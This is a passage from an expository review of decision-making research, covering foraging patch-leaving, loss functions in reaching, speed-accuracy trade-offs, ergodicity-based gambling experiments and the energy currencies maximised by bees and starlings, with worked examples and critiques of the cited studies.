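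| What the rats did | 1.9 presses more | 2.3 presses fewer | not tested |

Only a preference for early rewards predicts both of the rats' responses. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to one experiment, because a penalty for leaving and a curved utility function each explained overharvesting well in earlier studies that did not vary when the delay occurred.

A rat might instead misjudge time, for example by underestimating the wait after a reward. Kane and colleagues tested this with eight other rats by lengthening that wait from 3 to 12 seconds. The rats left 1.4 presses earlier with the longer wait, so they did take it into account, and they overstayed by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers predicted that the longer wait would increase overstaying if rats underestimated it, but also if they preferred early rewards. The result therefore counts somewhat against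 both explanations, and the case for time preference depends more on how well the models fit across all the tasks.

The best-fitting model values a reward of size $r$ after a delay $t$ as

$$\left[\omega e^{-\beta t}+(1-\omega)e^{-\delta t}\right]r,$$

so that one part of the value fades quickly and the other slowly. The same eight rats also chose between a small reward after 1 second and a reward of the same size or larger after 1 to 6 seconds. For three of them, the discounting that the researchers had estimated from foraging predicted these choices better than discounting estimated from the choice task itself. For the other five it did not, so the two behaviours may share a cause without being governed by exactly the same preferences.

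Time preference can also reflect a belief about risk, since discounting at a constant rate is equivalent to assuming a constant risk of losing future rewards. The rats' discounting was steep over short delays and shallower over longer ones, which a known constant risk wouldn't produce. Kane and colleagues mention theoretical work in which this shape arises because the forager is less able to predict the timing of more distant rewards. The rats' apparent impatience could therefore be another result of uncertainty.

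*Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that overstaying rats may also be balancing sugar water against predation risk, energy use and chances to learn about their surroundings. This explanation could fit almost any length of stay unless an experiment varies those factors too.

### Random departures

The theorem says that a forager should leave identical patches at exactly the same moment, but real foragers vary a lot. In the three data sets that Scholey and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of an individual's stays was about 20 to 50% of the average, even for the same kind of patch in the same environment. Their model gives the forager a probability of leaving at each step,

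$$P(\text{leave})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c+Br}},$$

where $r$ is the current reward, $B$ is the weight the forager gives it and $c$ is a bias that doesn't depend on reward. The weight is larger in poor environments, so foragers stay longer there.

For patches whose rewards decline exponentially, as in both human games, the model unexpectedly predicts, over a wide range of weights, that stays in rich patches will be longer but no more variable than stays in poor ones. For the rats, whose rewards fell by a fixed amount each time, it predicts more variable stays in the environment where stays are shorter. The data matched both predictions. One model therefore accounts for patterns in people and rats that seemed to need different explanations.

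Scholey and colleagues conclude that overharvesting could come from giving the current reward too much weight, even when the forager knows the rewards perfectly. This weight, $B$, affects both how random the choices are and how low the reward must fall before the forager is as likely to leave as to stay. If $c$ is −3, the reward must fall to 3 when $B$ is 1, but to 2 when $B$ is 1.5. Waiting for a lower reward could equally reflect a low estimate of what other patches offer or a dislike of leaving. The model gives good evidence that departures are partly random, but it doesn't explain why the weight is too large.

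They also argue against uncertainty as the source of the variability, because uncertainty should shrink with experience, yet stays were about as variable in the second half of each environment as in the first. But the participants had practised beforehand and may already have learned most of what they could. Constant variability also doesn't rule out a constant error in the average stay.

In the worked example, overstaying was a sensible response to poor timing. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, cite similar earlier proposals that foragers overstay because leaving early does more harm than leaving late, or because overstaying makes their variability less harmful. If that is right, individuals whose stays vary more should also overstay more, as long as they know how variable they are. In Scholey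 and colleagues' account, by contrast, the forager weights rewards wrongly and would do better with a different weight.

### When the theorem sets the wrong standard

Some departures from the theorem are correct because its assumptions don't hold. Foragers often know what is nearby and can choose where to go. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior* (Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck, 2021), people left sites at higher reward levels and earned more overall when they could choose which site to visit.

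Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, made this choice less direct. Players collected treasure on three islands, where the starting rewards drifted slowly up and down. Each harvest took 3 seconds and reduced the next reward by 12% on average, and each journey took 10 seconds. To travel, players chose between two boats, each of which went to its usual island 80% and to the other one 20% of the time. The 127 players in the analysis left earlier when the other islands had recently been rich and later when those islands had been poor. This effect was stronger in players whose choice of boat showed more planning.

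The researchers then simulated players who compared the current reward with a mixture of the overall average and the average at the other two islands. Players whose choices were fairly consistent earned most when the other islands made up about 30% of the mixture. Players whose choices were very random earned most when they ignored the overall average. So a player may be right to stay after the current reward has dropped below the overall average if the other islands are poor. These simulations compare rules of one type and don't establish the best possible policy.

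A deadline also changes how long a forager should stay in a patch. Suppose the forager in the worked example reaches a patch with 10 minutes left and the next patch is 5 minutes away. It should stay to the end and collect 8.6 units, because dividing its time evenly between the two patches would give only 7.9. With 12 minutes left, it should leave after 3.5 minutes and spend another 3.5 in the next patch, which gives 10.1 units, compared with 9.1 for staying. The theorem has it leave after 5.7 minutes in both cases, which is too early with 10 minutes left and too late with 12.

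Simonelli and colleagues therefore calculated a new optimum for their video game. An astronaut had 25 or 50 seconds to collect coins from four areas with five boxes each. Successive boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in a rich area, and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a poor area. The 34 participants knew whether all four areas were rich or only two were, but not which two. On average, they needed 3.4 seconds to open another box in the same area and 6.1 seconds to reach one in a new area. The researchers used each person's times to build a tree of all possible sequences of choices, and found the one with the highest expected total of coins.

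When areas differed, people opened too few boxes if their first area was rich and too many if it was poor. In the 50-second rounds, they opened too few in the first area overall. Kilpatrick and colleagues predict this difference between rich and poor areas for uncertain foragers, but random choice could also produce it. The optimal player often opened all five boxes in a rich area when time was long, and only one in a poor area when time was short. When opening all five is optimal, any error makes the stay too short. Uncertainty also mattered, because people left poor areas sooner and stayed longer in rich ones once they could work out which of the remaining areas were rich.

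Players can also leave too early under time pressure. In *BitterBuster* (Kasarda, Bahuguna and colleagues, 2026), 60 people explored a virtual town to find and classify creatures. In a 20-minute round, they typically left a neighbourhood at about the point that is optimal under the theorem. In two later rounds of 10 minutes, they left while it was still yielding more than their average. The short rounds always came last, so practice may have contributed to the earlier departures.

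### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by testing the same people under several conditions. In one, a screen would show the travel time, the type of patch and how fast it runs down. If people believe the screen, this should eliminate overstaying caused by uncertainty or false beliefs, but not overstaying caused by impatience or a dislike of leaving.

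In another condition, people would set their departure time before they reach the patch. They could no longer leave at random from moment to moment, and the next reward would no longer be immediate when they decided. Someone with a time preference like the rats' should choose a shorter stay in advance than on the spot. If setting the time in advance brings people closer to the optimum, the experimenter could then move a delay from after the reward to before it, as Kane and colleagues did. This should affect impatient people but not people who leave at random.

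If people still overstay when they know everything and decide in advance, the most likely of these explanations is that they dislike leaving. Paying them a bonus for each departure would be a poor test of this by itself, because it would shorten the stays of people who dislike leaving and also of people who think a 5-minute journey takes 10. Telling people the true travel time should change only the behaviour of those who had overestimated it.

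## How does the choice of utility function change what is predicted?

A forager that stays too long may have false beliefs, unusual preferences or poor timing, and an experimenter can rarely change one of these without affecting the others. In a calculation, we can easily keep the generative model the same, change only the utility function, and see how much the best action changes.

### Where to aim

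Suppose a person reaches for a very small target without seeing their hand. A computer shifts the cursor to the right of the hand by 0, 10 or 40 millimetres, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The person knows these probabilities but not which shift comes next, and has to choose how far to the left to aim.

| Correction | Hits | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 40% | 15 mm | 510 mm² |
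| 10 mm | 30% | 13 mm | 310 mm² |
| 15 mm | 0% | 15 mm | 285 mm² |

To hit the target as often as possible, the person should make no correction, because the most common shift is zero. To minimise the average error, they should correct by 10 millimetres, the median shift. To minimise the average squared error, which counts large errors more heavily, they should correct by 15 millimetres, the mean shift, although they would then miss every time.

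The loss function matters here only because the shifts are lopsided. If they were spread symmetrically around a single peak, the best correction would be the same for all three goals.

In another experiment from 2004, Körding and Wolpert used skewed errors to infer people's loss functions for pointing with a finger. They compared where people aimed with the best place to aim under each candidate loss function. Two functions fitted well: a power of the error, $|e|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 1.7, and an inverted Gaussian, $1-\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$, with a width $\sigma$ of about 2 centimetres. The power function lies between absolute error ($\alpha=1$) and squared error ($\alpha=2$). The inverted Gaussian levels off, so a miss of 10 centimetres is about as bad as a miss of 20. In the example of the shifted cursor, the best correction is about 13 millimetres under the power function and about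 9 under the inverted Gaussian.

The errors in that experiment reached only about 3 centimetres, a range over which the two functions are hard to tell apart. *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* (Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart, 2015) therefore used a much less precise kind of control. Its 24 participants followed a moving line by tensing their forearm muscles to steer a cursor. Even without added noise, their typical error was about 1 centimetre, compared with 0.025 centimetres for the finger. The best exponent was 1.69, almost the same as before, but the inverted Gaussian fitted only when its width was about 17 centimetres.

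This favours the power function, which has no built-in distance scale, so if every shift becomes ten times as large, the best correction does too. However, Sensinger and colleagues asked participants to keep the cursor on the line on average. Someone who takes that literally will put the mean of the cursor positions on the line, which minimises squared error. The exponent may therefore partly reflect how people understood the instructions.

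In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (2017), Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues tested whether paying for hits changes where people aim. They told 90 people to hit a target, and shifted the unseen cursor sideways by an amount drawn from a skewed distribution. A correction of 5.4 millimetres minimised squared error, while one of 10.7 millimetres produced the most hits. After each of 500 reaches, one group saw where the cursor had ended up. Another group learned only whether it had hit the target. When it had, the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and the participant earned 2 Canadian cents. A third group received both kinds of feedback.

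People who learned only whether they had hit the target came close to the correction that produced the most hits. Those who saw their errors came close to minimising squared error. Paying the third group to hit the target made no detectable difference, and they kept missing it. An earlier experiment by Cashaback and colleagues, with 30 people making 2,000 reaches each, gave the same result. The average exponent on the error was 1.99, close to the 2 of squared error.

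People may simply have corrected their aim by a fraction of each error they saw. Their aim would then settle where the errors average zero, which is also where the average squared error is smallest. They would behave as if they had a squared-error loss function without ever judging how bad a large miss is. This seems more plausible than people caring more about squared errors than about money.

In the task with the green and red circles, people could see where they landed and still came close to earning the most money. But they could also see the penalty region and had to allow only for the scatter of their own movements, whereas Cashaback and colleagues' participants had to discover a hidden, lopsided shift. Even in the group that learned only whether they had hit the target, individuals may not have been maximising their hits. The best correction depends on how much a person's movements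 scatter, but the researchers found no relationship between individuals' scatter and their corrections.

### How long to look

Someone who may answer a question whenever they like has to decide how long to look first. A longer look makes the answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of such decisions, assumes that the observer adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, give the resulting error rate and average decision time as

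$$\text{error rate}=\frac{1}{1+e^{2kS}},\qquad \text{decision time}=k\tanh(kS),$$

where $S$ measures how much information the observer extracts per second, and $k$ is the threshold divided by the average speed at which the evidence builds up.

Suppose $S$ is 1, a correct answer earns a drop of water, and each trial takes 3 seconds plus the decision time. Someone who cares only about accuracy should set the threshold as high as possible, and so hardly ever answer. Someone who wants the most water per minute should take about 0.58 seconds to decide on average, which makes them correct 84% of the time and earns them about 14.1 drops per minute. Taking 1.9 seconds would raise accuracy to 98% but lower earnings to 12.0 drops per minute.

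A beginner should be quicker still, if all that matters is the water coming in now. With $S$ at 0.1, the best average decision time is only about 0.2 seconds, with 57% correct. But a beginner who barely looks will also learn slowly. In Masís and colleagues' model, when accuracy is near 50%,

$$\text{learning speed}\propto\frac{D}{D+N},\qquad \text{reward rate}\approx\frac{1/2}{D+N},$$

where $D$ is the decision time and $N$ is the rest of the trial. With $N$ at 3 seconds, a beginner who takes 1 second instead of 0.2 learns four times as fast and gives up 20% of the current reward rate.

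Whether answering slowly at first is worthwhile depends on how long the task lasts. If, as a crude approximation, the beginner jumps to the skilled level after one hour of slow answers or four hours of fast ones, slow answers earn more water in total when the task lasts longer than about 1.4 hours. An observer who maximises the current reward rate and one who maximises the total both value only water, but they should behave quite differently at first.

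Masís and colleagues trained 26 rats to classify objects on a screen by licking one of two ports. A correct answer earned water and a wrong one led to a timeout. Early in training, the rats responded too slowly to maximise their current reward rate. One rat initially gave up more than 20% of the reward rate it could have achieved. By the end, about 60% of the rats were earning more than 99% of the maximum for their level of skill.

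The 99% is easier to reach than it seems, because here too the reward changes little near the optimum. In the worked example with $S$ at 1, any average decision time between about 0.4 and 0.8 seconds earns at least 99% of the maximum. The early slowness is more informative, but it could come from general caution or unfamiliarity with the equipment, so the researchers ran two further experiments with rats that already knew the task.

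In one experiment, researchers gave 12 rats new objects to learn and made seven respond more slowly than usual and five more quickly. The slow group learned faster. Its reward rate was lower at first but overtook the other group's about halfway through, and its total reward tended to be higher by the end. This shows that longer looks help rats learn, but not that rats choose to take longer for that reason.

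The other experiment tested their choice. Sixteen rats received new visible objects, and eight received objects so transparent that there was little or nothing to learn. With the visible objects, the rats slowed down for many sessions before returning to their usual speed. With the transparent ones, they slowed down only briefly in the first session and then answered faster than before. A fixed habit of responding slowly can't explain this difference.

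However, a rat that mainly wanted to be correct might also look longer at a difficult object as long as looking might help, and give up once it found that looking made no difference. At the start, the rats also responded faster than they should have to maximise their total reward. In Masís and colleagues' simulations, a simple policy that starts with a moderately high threshold and gradually lowers it earned 99% as much as the best policy. The rats' behaviour resembled this simple policy, so they could have earned nearly the maximum without planning to.

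### When the second-best option also pays

In the rats' task, a wrong answer earned nothing. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, argue that in most natural choices, an animal instead gets the value of whatever it chooses. For example, a bird that picks the smaller of two berries still gets to eat that berry.

Suppose a bird is choosing between two berries worth 8 and 10, and each second of deliberation reduces its reward by 0.5. Choosing at random gives 9 on average and a perfect choice gives 10, so deliberation can gain at most 1, and the bird should spend no more than two seconds on it on average. If an experimenter instead gave a reward of 10 for the better berry and nothing for the other, perfect accuracy would be worth 5 more than guessing, and up to ten seconds of deliberation could be worthwhile. If the berries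 were equally good, the bird should take either one immediately.

By contrast, an observer who uses the threshold that suits the rats' task takes longer when the two options are equal. The evidence then favours neither option, so the observer answers only when random noise reaches the threshold. With the numbers from the worked example, this takes about 0.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.58 seconds when one answer is better, even though the choice matters least when the options are equal.

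Pirrone and colleagues accept that the standard model can handle these cases if the observer adjusts the threshold to the options' values. But they object that an animal would need to know those values before each choice, which it rarely does in nature. They prefer a mechanism that Marshall and other researchers had based on how honeybee swarms choose a nest site. It quickly selects one of two equally good options, but delays choosing between two equally poor ones in case a better one appears.

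They make an important exception for an animal that may be near a predator. Accuracy matters much more in that case because mistaking danger for safety can be fatal. Their claim that most natural decisions are like the choice between berries is plausible, but they support it with examples and do not count how often animals face each kind of decision. An animal also needs time to find out that two options are equally good, and until it does, it cannot know that further deliberation is pointless.

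How an animal values time also affects the prediction. If each second subtracts a fixed amount from the reward's value, how long the animal should take to choose between two options depends on how much their values differ, and hardly at all on how good both are. If each second instead reduces the reward's value by 10%, waiting a second subtracts 0.2 when the options are worth about 2, but 1 when they are worth about 10. The animal should then decide faster when both options are better, even if the difference between them is the same.

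In *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (2022), Marshall, Reina and colleagues looked for this pattern in choices among three equal options. In an online experiment, 117 people had to pick the brightest of three grey patches. When all three were equally bright, people answered faster if the patches were brighter. The researchers also placed 200 slime moulds (single-celled organisms) near three identical pieces of food. The richer the food, the sooner they reached a piece.

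Marshall and colleagues argue that this pattern points to a proportional cost of time. A fixed cost of time can produce the same pattern in choices between two options if utility doesn't rise in proportion to the reward. They calculate that this alternative predicts only a weak effect with three options.

The inference assumes that brightness and food quality affect only value. The people were judging brightness and did not receive it as a reward, and a bright patch may simply be easier to see quickly. Richer food may also attract a slime mould more strongly or make it move faster, so its arrival time includes more than the time it spends deciding. The calculations show that how time enters the utility function matters, but these experiments are rather indirect evidence about which form is correct.

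### Gambles that compound

Suppose a coin toss adds 50% to a person's wealth if it lands heads and removes 40% if tails. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, use this bet to show that the expected result of a gamble can be misleading. On average, one round multiplies wealth by $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, a gain of 5%. But over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. Wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% per round in the long run, because $\sqrt{0.9}$ is about 0.95.

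The table shows what happens to a person who starts with 100 and bets everything each time.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |

The average grows because a few players become extremely rich, while a typical player loses almost everything.

A person whose utility is proportional to wealth should accept the bet every time. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth should refuse it, because the average change in the logarithm is $\frac{1}{2}\ln 0.9$, or about −0.05. Both are special cases of a utility function with one parameter,

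$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

where $x$ is wealth and $\eta$ measures risk aversion. Utility is linear when $\eta$ is 0 and approaches the logarithm as $\eta$ approaches 1. For this bet, the person should accept if $\eta$ is below about 0.49 and refuse if it is higher.

Someone with logarithmic utility should still bet on the coin if they can choose how much to stake. They should bet a quarter of their wealth each round, which makes their wealth grow by about 0.6% per round in the long run. This is an example of the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximise long-run growth.

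If heads instead adds 50 coins and tails removes 40, however much the person has, wins and losses no longer compound. Over many rounds, the average gain per round approaches the expected 5 coins. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) calls the change in wealth "ergodic" in this case, meaning its average over time equals its average over the possible outcomes. The paper also describes such gambles as very unrealistic, since the amounts people can win or lose usually depend on how much they have.

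Ergodicity economics assumes that people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that this leads to the same choices as maximising expected utility, provided that the utility function is the transformation of wealth that makes its changes ergodic. That function is linear when gains add up and logarithmic when they compound. A person who always wants the fastest growth will therefore seem to change their utility function between the two situations.

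The mathematics doesn't show that people should want to maximise long-run growth. Expected utility theory has never required people to maximise expected wealth, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738. A person who values each additional coin equally can accept all 100 rounds in the table without contradicting themselves. They will probably lose nearly everything, but to them a small chance of an enormous fortune makes up for it. Maximising long-run growth would work against their goal of maximising expected wealth.

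A bet's long-run growth rate may also take many rounds to show in a person's wealth. In the table, someone who takes the bet still has a 38% chance of being ahead after ten rounds. In *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), the more choices agents make between gambles, the more likely the agent that maximises its growth rate is to be the richest. A person who expects only a few rounds therefore has less reason to care about the long-run rate.

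### Do people change how they gamble?

Meder and colleagues tested the theory with 18 participants, who started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner, about 155 dollars. Participants first learned how each of nine images affected their wealth. On one day the images added or removed fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles. Each gamble would apply one of two images with equal probability. Participants didn't see the results, and at the end of the day the experimenters applied ten of their chosen gambles.

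All 18 participants were more averse to risk when the images multiplied their wealth. The most likely values of $\eta$ were about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, close to the predicted 0 and 1. A utility function that stays the same on both days can't account for this change.

The evidence for logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day is stronger than the evidence for linear utility on the additive day. Linear and logarithmic utility predict different answers for only 25 of the 312 choices. In these cases, people chose the logarithmic answer about 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and about 49% on the additive day, so people showed no preference for the linear answer in these cases on the additive day. The low estimate of $\eta$ for that day comes from fitting the utility function to all the choices.

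Economists disputed the interpretation. According to Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, critics including Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) and Ford and Kay (2022) pointed to other differences between the two days. Participants may have been less certain about the outcomes on one day, or may have expected to reach different levels of wealth on the two days. Limits on wealth may also have affected the two days differently.

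A limit on payments can change which bets a person should accept. Meder and colleagues paid each participant between 0 and 2,000 kroner per day. Suppose someone starts with 1,000 kroner and wants only the highest expected payment. Ten rounds of the bet that adds 50% or removes 40% would have an expected payment of about 1,629 kroner without the limit but only about 853 with it, so this person should refuse. Ten rounds of the bet that adds 500 kroner or removes 400 have an expected payment of about 1,246 kroner with the limit, so the person should accept. If participants knew or guessed that there was a limit, they could have avoided risk on the multiplicative day without having logarithmic utility.

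Skjold and colleagues ran a new version to address these criticisms. Participants could see their wealth throughout, every choice changed it immediately, and the final payment was proportional to it. The payment could reach 5,000 kroner but averaged 500, so an upper limit should have mattered much less. They registered their predictions and analysis before collecting the data. All 58 participants in the analysis were more averse to risk when gains compounded. The most likely group value of $\eta$ was 1.06 when gains compounded and 0.10 when they didn't.

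People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other. Participants therefore seem to have had lasting differences in their attitudes to risk, although how gains accumulated had a larger effect.

This makes it much less likely that the limits or hidden results caused the original finding. But it is not an independent replication, because Peters was one of the researchers and another, Oliver Hulme, had worked on the first experiment. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), a study by a separate group, also compared the two kinds of gamble. Skjold and colleagues report that its participants became more averse to risk under compounding only when they had to decide quickly. Their own participants had 2.2 seconds for each choice. The change in behaviour may therefore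 depend on a quick impression of the gambles, and could disappear when people have time to think.

One such impression would be enough to produce the main result. In Meder and colleagues' experiment, the nine images were evenly spaced in kroner on the additive day and on a logarithmic scale on the multiplicative day. If a participant ignored the amounts, ranked the images from 1 to 9 and chose the gamble with the higher total rank, they would appear to have linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, without considering long-run growth.

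For example, with nine evenly spaced factors from a half to 2, a gamble between the worst and best images has a total rank of 10, as does a gamble between the fourth and sixth, which multiply wealth by about 0.84 and 1.19. Someone who adds ranks or has logarithmic utility is indifferent between these gambles. Someone with linear utility strongly prefers the first, because it multiplies wealth by 1.25 on average, compared with about 1.02 for the second.

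The spacing in Skjold and colleagues' version was less regular but followed roughly the same pattern. They ruled out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice that had just paid off, but this doesn't rule out ranking the images, which doesn't require responding to recent results. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by making most of the images similar and a few of them extreme. As long as the order stayed the same, changing how much the extreme images affected wealth would then alter the choices of people who want their wealth to grow, but not those of people who add ranks.

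## What do animals maximise when they forage?

Animals alive today descend from animals that survived and reproduced, so behavioural ecologists can work out what an animal should value before watching it choose. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, contrast this approach with descriptive models in psychology and economics, which derive the utility function from observed behaviour. Researchers who infer a utility function from people's gambles, for example, have only those gambles as evidence of what people want.

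In principle, the utility of an action is its effect on fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins compare actions by reproductive value, the number of future descendants an animal can expect given its current state. An animal that isn't breeding should choose the action with the highest expected reproductive value. The benefits of eating a meal and escaping a hawk can then be measured on the same scale.

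Hardly anyone can measure reproductive value for a single decision. Suppose one foraging habit gives a bird 0.01 more surviving chicks on average than another, and the number of chicks varies between birds with a standard deviation of 2. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher would need more than 600,000 birds in each group. Measurement is even harder for worker bees, because they usually have no offspring and contribute to fitness only through the colony. As *Optimality Explanations* points out, modellers therefore usually replace fitness with something easier to measure, such as average energy intake. Ecologists call this substitute a currency.

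Theorists have shown that natural selection maximises a fixed quantity only under restrictive conditions, partly because the best behaviour often depends on what other animals do. For example, a rich patch is a poor choice if every competitor is already there. Natural selection therefore doesn't determine the currency by itself, and any proposed currency is a hypothesis about what mattered to an animal's ancestors.

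### Rate and efficiency

Let $E$ be the energy an animal gains, $C$ the energy it spends and $T$ the time it takes. The three most common currencies are

$$\text{gross rate}=\frac{E}{T},\qquad \text{net rate}=\frac{E-C}{T},\qquad \text{efficiency}=\frac{E}{C}.$$

Some researchers define efficiency as $(E-C)/C$, which is always lower by exactly 1 and so ranks options the same way.

Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994), in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*, give an example in which maximising net rate and maximising efficiency lead to different choices. An animal can gain 2 joules by using 1, or gain 5 by using 3. Suppose each option takes a minute and the animal has to keep to one of them all day.

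| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained per minute | 2 J | 5 J |
| Energy spent per minute | 1 J | 3 J |
| Net rate | 1 J per minute | 2 J per minute |
| Efficiency | 2 | 1.67 |
| Net gain from 100 minutes of foraging | 100 J | 200 J |
| Net gain from eating 600 J of food | 300 J | 240 J |

Ydenberg and colleagues propose that animals maximise their total net energy gain over the day. An animal achieves this by maximising its net rate of gain if time limits how much it can eat, and by maximising efficiency if digestion does. For example, an animal that can digest only 600 joules a day and has hours to spare will eat the same amount however hard it works, so it keeps more of that energy by working less hard. Early foraging theorists rejected efficiency because the high-effort option leaves the animal with more energy, but that is true only when time is the limit.

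The calculation changes for an animal that collects food for its young or its colony, because it also has to feed itself. Let $b$ be the rate at which it delivers food, $c$ the rate at which it spends energy on deliveries, and $s$ the net rate at which it regains energy while feeding itself. After $t$ minutes of deliveries it has spent $ct$, which takes $ct/s$ minutes to recover. If it has $T$ minutes in total, it can deliver

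$$B=\frac{b\,s}{s+c}\,T.$$

When the animal regains energy very slowly, $B$ is close to $(b/c)\,sT$, so it should choose the most efficient option. When it regains energy very quickly, $B$ is close to $bT$, so it should deliver as fast as it can. If the gains in the table were deliveries, the animal should switch from low to high effort once it can regain more than a third of a joule per minute.

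This would explain why the same species might seem to maximise different currencies at different times. It also makes the proposal hard to test on existing data. Ydenberg and colleagues could not determine whether time or energy had limited the animals in the studies they reviewed. They suggest an experiment that changes only how quickly animals can feed themselves.

### Honeybees and bumblebees

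A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, a kind of second stomach. She often leaves with the crop only partly full, even when the flowers still hold plenty of nectar. One reason may be that flying with a heavier load uses more energy.

Suppose that a honeybee gets 5 joules from each flower and uses $4+0.2n+0.01n^2$ joules on a trip to $n$ flowers, where the last term is the energy used to carry the nectar. The trip takes $200+10n$ seconds, and her crop holds the nectar of 100 flowers. Her net rate is highest if she goes home after about 82 flowers, but her efficiency is highest after 20. Both currencies predict a partly filled crop, so only the size of the load can distinguish them. In the experiments with artificial flowers that Ydenberg and colleagues review, honeybees' loads clearly matched the predictions for efficiency, not net rate.

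Efficiency could matter to a honeybee because flying wears out her body. If the bee in the example can spend 1,200 joules on foraging in her lifetime, she will bring home about 10,000 joules by visiting 20 flowers per trip, but only about 5,600 by visiting 82. But the colony has to wait longer for the larger total, and a growing colony may need the energy sooner.

For years, bumblebees seemed to maximise their net rate of energy gain rather than their efficiency. In *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, Charlton and Houston (2010) took four studies that a standard textbook had cited as examples of net-rate maximising and calculated what bees maximising efficiency would do. In one of the studies, Best and Bierzychudek had watched bumblebees climb foxgloves, where the upper flowers hold less nectar. A bee maximising her net rate should leave after the fourth flower, and one maximising efficiency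 after the fifth. The bees left after 4.55 flowers on average.

In another study, Hodges calculated that a bumblebee maximising its net rate should leave a plant if the first flower contains less than 0.25 microlitres of nectar. For a bee maximising efficiency, the threshold is 0.19. Hodges tested the prediction with flowers containing 0, 0.5 or 1.5 microlitres. Both thresholds lie between 0 and 0.5, so the test could not distinguish the two currencies. The other two studies could not distinguish them either. All four results are consistent with net-rate maximising, but none is evidence for it over efficiency.

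Charlton and Houston recommend changing how much energy the food contains. In the honeybee example, if every flower had twice as much sugar, a full crop would give the highest net rate, but the most efficient load would still be 20 flowers.

Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, separated the currencies by making some flowers tiring to use. They gave 36 bumblebees a choice between horizontal and vertical artificial flowers, all slippery. A bee could stand on a horizontal flower but usually had to hover at a vertical one, which raised the energy she used per visit from 0.13 to 1.72 joules and the time from 14 to 21 seconds.

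For twelve of the bees, the vertical flowers held 50% sugar solution and the horizontal ones 35%. By the end, these bees drank from vertical flowers on only about 12% of visits. For another twelve, the horizontal flowers held 20% instead, and these bees kept using the vertical flowers almost exclusively. They would have been more efficient on the horizontal flowers, but their net rate would have been about the same. Pattrick and colleagues conclude that bumblebees maximise net rate.

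The experiment is better evidence against efficiency than for net rate. Where the bees switched, switching increased both. Where they stayed, neither kind of flower offered a clearly higher net rate, so they may have stayed out of habit, having learned to use the vertical flowers when the surface was still rough and easy to grip. Two of the twelve did switch. The experiment also can't really distinguish net rate from gross rate, because a full drop of the 50% solution contains about 140 joules, so even hovering uses little energy compared with what the bee gains.

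A difference between the species would make some sense. According to the University of Cambridge, where the researchers did the work, bumblebees store only a little nectar in the nest, so a colony depends more on what its workers bring back immediately. Researchers could test this explanation by giving bumblebee colonies a large store and seeing whether the workers become more efficient.

However, honeybees may not always maximise efficiency. In *Honeybee economics*, Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016) measured how much energy 22 honeybees used while drinking sugar solution. When the solution flowed freely, the bees spent energy on warming themselves, which let them drink faster. When the researchers limited the flow, warming up couldn't speed up drinking, and the bees saved energy where they could. Stabentheiner and Kovac describe this as a switch from maximising net intake rate to maximising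 efficiency.

But a bee that always maximises her net rate would do the same. If the feeder determines how much she gets and how long it takes, the only way to raise $(E-C)/T$ is to reduce $C$. The researchers also found no sign that bees became more efficient by leaving with a partly filled crop. They measured efficiency only at the feeder, though, and the heavy-load explanation concerns the flight home.

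### To walk or to fly

Bautista and colleagues compared the currencies more directly in *To walk or to fly?* (2001). They let starlings earn food either by walking, which uses little energy but brings in food slowly, or by flying, which uses more energy but brings in food faster. For each of 11 amounts of flying per reward, they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds chose the two equally often. At that point, the two options should be worth the same in whatever currency the birds use.

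Suppose a bird can either fly or walk to a reward of 100 joules. Flying takes 4 seconds and uses 10 joules per second, while walking uses 2 joules per second. The walking time at which the bird should be indifferent between the two depends on which currency it maximises. If it maximises gross rate, that time is also 4 seconds. If it maximises net rate, flying is worth $(100-40)/4=15$ joules per second, and walking is worth the same when it takes about 5.9 seconds. If it maximises efficiency, the energy gained per joule spent, it should accept up to 20 seconds of walking.

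Both the values of the starlings' indifference points and the way they changed with flying effort strongly supported net rate. This is better evidence than most of the bee studies provide, because the researchers compared three currencies at 11 levels of flying effort, and the predictions differed enough for the results to contradict two of them.

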